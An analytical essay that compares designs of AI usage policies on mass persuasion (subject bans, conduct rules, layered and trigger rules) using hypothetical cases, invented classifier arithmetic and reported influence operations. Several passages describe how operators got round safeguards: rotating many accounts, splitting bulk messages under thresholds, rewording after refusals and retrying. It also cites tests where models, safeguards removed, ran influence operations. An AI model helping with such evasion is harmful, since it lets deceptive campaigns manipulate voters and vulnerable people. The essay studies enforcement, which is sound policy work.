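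The ban would stop more exploitation only if the model caught fewer than half of the exploitative requests, and it would still block 900 harmless letters. These figures are invented, and the case for the ban would be stronger if exploitation were far more common in religious requests than in others. A company that adopted the ban today would be guessing, because there is no known trial of AI conversion and no known count of how often missionaries use AI to exploit people.

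## Which designs of rule hold up in hard cases?

Setting the same basic standards of conduct for all persuasion, and adding duties where a subject carries extra risk, handles hard cases better than banning a subject. But these rules can still allow someone to send 500 honest letters that exploit people's grief. A rule triggered by the number of messages or the vulnerability of the recipients could stop them. Any design also depends on what a company can detect. Companies can count messages fairly reliably, but they often can't tell whether a message is true.

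### Four designs

A subject ban forbids persuasion on a topic. The version compared here forbids mass political campaigning, as OpenAI does.

A conduct rule forbids lies, fake identities, hidden sponsors, threats and exploitation on any subject.

A layered rule starts with those prohibitions and adds duties by domain. Campaign messages must name their sponsor and disclose the use of AI, sales messages must give the price and explain how to cancel, and a qualified person must review health advice meant for an individual. The rule adds no duties for religion, because almost every reason to restrict religious persuasion also applies in other domains.

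A trigger rule applies to persuasion on any subject when a customer wants to send more than 100 unsolicited messages, or to tailor a message using someone's grief, illness or debt. The customer must then verify their identity and let recipients opt out, and the model leaves out any mention of that grief, illness or debt.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Who bears the cost | How to enforce it |
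|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ban | Mass campaigning, honest or not | The same tactics on other subjects | Campaigns, especially those with few staff | Sort requests by topic |
| Conduct rule | Fake supporters, invented cures, false authority | Lies that a request doesn't reveal | Satirists and novelists whose requests look deceptive | Investigate whole accounts |
| Layered rule | The same, plus undisclosed campaign mail and unreviewed medical advice | Senders who disguise their purpose | Senders in the domains with extra duties | Investigate accounts and check for disclosures |
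| Trigger rule | Bulk mail and tailored appeals to vulnerable people | A harmful lie on a public web page | Anyone with a good reason to write to many people, such as a hospice | Count messages and look for sensitive facts |

Actual policies mix these designs. OpenAI says that in practice its ban depends on scale as well as subject. Tech Policy Press points out that the company's formal policy is broader and bans any use for political campaigning. A candidate who read only the formal policy might not realize that she could use ChatGPT to draft a speech. Anthropic's policy comes closest to the layered rule.

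### The 500 messages under each design

| Design | Church | Ballot measure | Meal subscription | Flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ban | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Conduct rule | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Layered rule | Probably allowed | Allowed with the sponsor's name and an AI disclosure | Allowed with the price and cancellation terms | Allowed after a qualified person reviews the letters |
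| Trigger rule | Verified sender, no mention of her loss | Verified sender, no mention of her loss | Verified sender, no mention of her loss | Verified sender, no mention of her loss |

The conduct rule does little here because the customer is honest. It might protect the widow from an appeal to her bereavement, depending on which reviewer read the letter.

The trigger rule applies equally to all four causes but affects them differently. The vaccine letter loses almost nothing, because its argument rests on the widow's age. The church has to drop its invitation to the Thursday bereavement group, which may be the most useful sentence in any of the four letters.

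The customer could also avoid the threshold by opening five accounts and writing 100 letters from each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade limits while producing fake news. A company that counts messages therefore has to link accounts, for example by payment details or overlapping lists of names.

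### A sermon on a ballot measure

A pastor asks ChatGPT to help him write a sermon urging his congregation to vote for a housing measure. OpenAI permits this because its campaigning rules allow remarks that a person will deliver. If he then asks for the same argument as an email to 2,000 church members, he breaks those rules, even though most of the members could have heard the sermon.

The conduct rule allows both, provided the pastor is truthful about the measure. The layered rule requires someone to decide whether the email is religious or political, which they can do by looking at what the pastor asks people to do. Here the pastor asks for votes, so a campaign's duties apply however much scripture the pastor quotes. Those duties would not apply if the pastor emailed members next week asking them to pray for homeless people.

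That test also helps with messages that contain more than one request. An email asking members to vote for the measure and buy a $20 yard sign would have to meet the duties for both campaigns and sales.

### A vaccine leaflet for Muslim parents

Some nasal flu vaccines contain pork gelatin. Suppose a health department wants a leaflet that tells Muslim parents this, quotes two local imams who consider the vaccine permissible, and explains that their children can have a gelatin-free injection instead.

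The leaflet is about health and religion, and some classifications would also count it as political. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, quotes Meta's definition of social issue ads, which includes advocacy on "important topics, like health and civil and social rights". Who Targets Me warned that Meta's European ban would affect government agencies advertising public health programs or harmless news such as a new park.

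A trigger rule could also go wrong here. If it treated religion as a sensitive fact, as European data law does, the model would have to remove the references to gelatin and the imams, and the parents would get a general leaflet that didn't answer their question. It would be more useful to check, as the conduct and layered rules require, whether the medical facts are right and whether the imams said what the leaflet claims.

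### A supplement and a prayer

A website sells arthritis capsules at $60 a bottle. It promises customers that they will be free of pain in 30 days if they take the capsules and pray each morning, and it tells them that stopping their prescription drugs will show faith.

A ban on political campaigning doesn't cover a seller who offers capsules and prayers. An AI company could ban the product instead. In 2023, OpenAI's rules barred customers from building products for unproven dietary supplements, among other things, according to the news site Semafor. But the company would have to update its list whenever a seller thought of a new product, and this seller could avoid the ban by dropping the capsules and charging for the prayers.

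The conduct rule is enough if reviewers apply it despite the religious wording. They can't test whether God hears prayers, but they can look for evidence that customers' pain disappears within 30 days, whatever the supposed cause. The advice to stop taking prescribed drugs is dangerous regardless of the religious belief behind it. An exemption for religious doctrine should therefore cover only claims that evidence can't settle. Otherwise, sellers could get false health claims exempted by adding religious wording.

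The layered rule would also require the seller to state the price and cancellation terms. The trigger rule probably would not cover the site, since one page addressed to everyone is neither bulk mail nor a tailored message.

### A chatbot that argues people out of their faith

Suppose an atheist society builds a chatbot called Reasons to Leave, which debates believers who visit its website. A company that banned mass religious persuasion would have to ban this chatbot too, although a classifier trained on sermons and tracts might not detect it. The company could check its decision by asking whether it would permit a similar chatbot, called Reasons to Believe, that argues for faith.

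The conduct rule allows both chatbots as long as visitors know what they are. It would forbid the society from presenting its chatbot as a Bible study helper while it gradually raised doubts.

Counting unsolicited messages works poorly for a chatbot, which might talk to 10,000 people who all chose to visit. The visitor's vulnerability matters more. If a 17-year-old tells a chatbot arguing against her faith that her parents will throw her out if she stops believing, it should stop pressing its case and help her think about where she would live. A chatbot arguing for a faith should do the same for someone whose family would throw him out for joining. The trigger rule as written covers grief, illness and debt but not dependence on family, so it would miss both visitors.

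### Invitations to the recently bereaved

A hospice, a church, a seller of prepaid funerals and a political party each want to write to everyone in town who lost a spouse this year. The trigger rule restricts all four equally, which is a poor result for the hospice because it offers free counseling and has no reason to write to anyone else.

The company could refine the rule by letting a sender use a sensitive fact to offer help with that problem, but not to strengthen an argument for something else. The hospice could then mention bereavement, and so could the church when describing its Thursday group. But the church could not tell the widow that her husband would have wanted her to be baptized. The party could tell her about a benefit for surviving spouses, but not that her husband would be alive if its opponents had funded the hospital.

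The funeral seller is still a hard case, because a funeral plan does relate to death and a new widow may be unusually willing to buy one. The layered rule would help somewhat by making the seller disclose the price and cancellation terms. A waiting period before she had to pay would probably help more.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

A rule against fake grassroots support would have covered all of one deceptive operation, while a subject ban would have caught only part of it. Anthropic found that someone in Kenya had used Claude to write tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy secretary for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used the same template to promote retail brands. A political ban would have missed the retail tweets, and OpenAI's definition might not even cover the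 praise for the energy secretary, which named no party, candidate or ballot measure.

Political operators also exploit people's religion. According to Anthropic, a platform linked to a technology company in Istanbul ran about a thousand fake accounts and used census data and millions of voter records to target Malaysians on race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. A ban on political campaigning would cover the platform, but its operators presented it as a defense against disinformation, so a reviewer who relied on their description would have misclassified it.

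One Iranian province's Islamic Propaganda Office used a seminary as the base for what its staff called "cognitive warfare". The Iranian operations in Anthropic's report treated propaganda as both a religious and a strategic duty. A company that restricted political persuasion but exempted religious persuasion would have had to decide which kind this was. A conduct rule against deception would apply either way, because the operators disguised government messages as the work of independent writers.

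Some cases involve targeting without any obvious lie. The Capitol Forum, a news service that covers regulation, tested a free chatbot from DeepAI while posing as a 12-year-old. It reported that the chatbot's ads targeted users by sensitive characteristics such as religion, health and immigration status. An ad chosen this way could be accurate, so a rule against deception might not stop it, but a trigger rule that covered children and sensitive data would.

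Political texting raises the question of scale more directly. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) describes bots that sound like candidates and hold personalized conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this information to shape later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use such tools to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Hearing from voters and persuading them are hard to separate. A bot might ask a man which issue worries him most, then send him the candidate's position on that issue a week later.

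OpenAI's ban covers both kinds of campaign chatbot. Under the layered rule, the bot could operate if it said it was a bot and named the campaign behind it.

### Why sorting by subject is error-prone

To enforce a ban on a subject, a company has to identify the requests about it. Suppose it receives 1,000,000 requests, and 1% are political. Its classifier, a program that sorts requests, catches 95% of the political ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

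| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Not political | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 29,300 |

The classifier sorts 98% of all requests correctly, but only about 32% of the requests it flags are political. Requests about other subjects are so common that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than there are political requests.

Most political requests don't break the ban either, since people also ask for help with civics homework or want to know where to vote. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 political requests ask for mass campaign messages, and the classifier catches 950 of those. Then about 3% of the flagged requests break the ban. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged request would need 977 hours. If the model refused everything flagged, it would turn away 28,350 requests that didn't break the ban to stop 950 that did.

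Looking for bulk messages before sorting by subject produces far fewer false flags. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests come from accounts that produce messages in bulk, including all 1,000 requests for campaign messages, and the other 19,000 have nothing to do with politics. The same classifier would flag 950 campaign requests and 380 others. About 71% of the flags would then be correct, and the reviewer would need 44 hours to check them all. However, the company might never check a customer who asked for one letter at a time.

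These figures are invented, but real systems can miss far more than 5%. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems failed to detect 92.3% of undeclared political ads in the EU. Since Meta banned political ads there, enforcement has varied by advertiser. Arning reports that NEM, a group linked to Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, launched 183 political ads worth at least €200,000. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large numbers of voters. Liberties found that Meta usually judged ads by their content and not by who placed them, which helps explain how a known campaign group could keep buying ads.

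Meta has also blocked ads that were not campaigning. When the ban began, Meta approved none of the ads from Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking outlet, according to SEE Check. It later approved most of the outlet's ads about European politics but blocked those about Donald Trump.

In France, many news organizations had obtained Meta's label for political advertisers because they expected it to keep them within the law. CJR, a magazine about journalism, reports that Meta's system then filtered out accounts with the label. The newspaper *La Croix* removed its label and got its ads back. Outlets that had declared themselves were easier to block than advertisers that had not, and small publishers had less time and money to appeal.

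### Why a deception classifier would miss most deception

Sorting persuasion by conduct avoids arguments about which subject a message belongs to, but a model often can't identify the conduct from a single request. If a customer asks for a testimonial from Maria, 58, whose knees stopped hurting after two weeks, the model can't tell whether Maria exists, who is paying for the testimonial, or whether the customer will sign it with his own name.

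Suppose 5,000 of 1,000,000 requests are part of a deceptive scheme. In 1,000 of them, the customer reveals the deception, for example by asking for 50 comments that seem to come from different people. The other 4,000 look like ordinary writing tasks. The classifier catches 90% of the revealing requests and wrongly flags 1% of those that look ordinary.

The classifier would flag 10,890 requests, of which only 940 (about 9%) would be deceptive. It would miss the other 4,060 of the 5,000 deceptive requests, or 81%. Even a classifier that caught every request whose wording shows deception would miss nearly 80% of the deceptive ones, because their text contains no evidence of it.

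The false alarms would affect particular kinds of writers, such as a novelist who needs a con man's letter, a fact-checker who pastes in a hoax to analyze it, or a comedian who wants a fake speech by a senator. Each of their requests looks more deceptive than the one about Maria's knees.

Investigators can do better by examining an account over time. The Kenyan operator's instructions revealed what he was doing, and the man in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." But Anthropic can only report the operations it finds, so its cases probably overrepresent people who were careless about what they typed. A more careful operator would ask for 50 friendly comments about electricity prices and not mention the fake accounts.

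Account-level investigation also requires the company to compare conversations that the customer may regard as private. A missionary's account may name people who are thinking of leaving their religion, and a leak could endanger them.

### What enforcement tests have found

OpenAI's political rule has been hard to enforce from the start. In March 2023, the company explicitly banned most campaigning. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that *The Washington Post* easily got ChatGPT to break the rule in a test later that year. Semafor reported that OpenAI was then building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text about elections or lobbying.

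The *Post* tested ChatGPT again in 2026, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the newspaper's findings. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts at reporters' request, aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. About a month later, it refused the same prompt. It also wrote an email seeking donations for a named candidate, then refused an identical request later the same day.

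ChatGPT refused to write the texts for mothers but offered to help with general fundraising language. That offer fits the Model Spec's rule on targeting better than it fits the usage policies' ban on mass messages. The model couldn't apply that ban without knowing how many people would receive the texts.

The *Post* also found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Most may have followed the rules, but two said in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising.

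*SpecEval* shows that even testing compliance is difficult. GPT-4.1's lower score on avoiding political manipulation is based on only 20 prompts, and the model is now old. AI judges graded the answers and sometimes applied loosely worded rules too literally. One rule required models to prevent imminent harm without being too prescriptive, and the judges marked models down for giving potentially life-saving CPR instructions. A rule against "manipulation" is at least as open to misreading.

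Anthropic's tests give better results for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 made almost no mistakes on 600 single-turn election requests. They did worse in simulated influence operations, in which a user works toward a deceptive campaign over several turns, as would happen in practice. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

A user can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt on Opus 4.7 had an independent 6% chance of success, a user who made five attempts would have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may notice repeated failures, but users learn from refusals. When Claude declined some of the Malaysian platform's requests, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued building.

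In another test, Anthropic asked whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human help. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half when the safeguards were removed. So the safeguards prevented misuse that the models were capable of, at least in this test.

All of these tests concern politics. Anthropic's rules on deception cover every subject, but neither company has published a comparable test of whether its model refuses to write for a fake ministry or to pressure a lonely person into joining a church.

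The layered rule depends partly on disclosure. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used detection software to estimate how much AI-generated material appeared in websites, emails and posts on X from a list of 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025. The amount rose significantly, and campaigns that used AI often did not disclose it.

Candidates in states with laws on AI in elections did not produce measurably less AI content overall, though they produced modestly less in federal races. This is weaker evidence against disclosure rules than it seems, because most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content and don't require a label on an AI-written web page that isn't deceptive. Detection software also makes mistakes, and the researchers had to leave out texts too short for it to assess. Unlike a state, an AI company knows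 when its model wrote a letter, so it could have the model add a disclosure automatically, though the customer could still delete it.

### The case for a blunt ban

Supporters of a subject ban can accept that it makes all these errors and still prefer it. Under the ban, a campaign knows in advance that it may not use ChatGPT for mass mailings, whereas under a conduct rule it has to guess what a reviewer will consider manipulative. The company also doesn't have to decide whether an attack on a candidate is fair, so it has fewer chances to favor a party. A ban is also a precaution in case AI persuasion turns out to be more harmful than experiments suggest, because an election can't be rerun once the harm is discovered.

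A ban can also work without stopping every violation. Political Capital concluded that most political ads disappeared from Google's and Meta's platforms after the companies banned them, although some government and proxy ads got through. A ban that stopped 90% of mass campaign letters would likewise greatly reduce the number voters receive.

The cost of enforcing a rule also matters. Sours (2025), in *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, attributed Meta's withdrawal from the European market partly to an "untenable level of complexity". A small AI company might also find it too complex to review every campaign's honesty in 50 countries.

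However, the ban is less clear than its supporters think. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, complained to the *Post* that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. The pastor's sermon and email raise the same difficulty. A campaign can tell that the ban covers 10,000 letters for a candidate, but it may struggle to tell whether the ban covers something between a private memo and a mass mailing.

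The ban puts little burden on the company, partly because its mistakes harm other people. In Europe, those harmed included fact-checkers and small magazines. In the United States, Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers' campaigns produced significantly more AI content than incumbents' did, so challengers would probably lose more from an effective ban. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* similarly argues that advertising bans favor bad actors and people whose posts social media algorithms already spread widely.

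Caution also puts honest campaigns at a disadvantage if only they exercise it. A volunteer who follows the policy will write her letters herself, while a rival who ignores it may get ChatGPT to write his on the second try. Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive who now runs a consulting firm, told the *Post* that some on the American left already ask why they should hold back if the right is using AI.

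These objections are weakest against a ban limited to bulk messages and campaign chatbots, which is roughly what OpenAI has. Volume is easier to detect than intent, and 10,000 letters that name a candidate in October are clearly political. A company could enforce such a ban with reasonable accuracy, but it would still need a conduct rule for the Kenyan shop promotions and the arthritis capsules.
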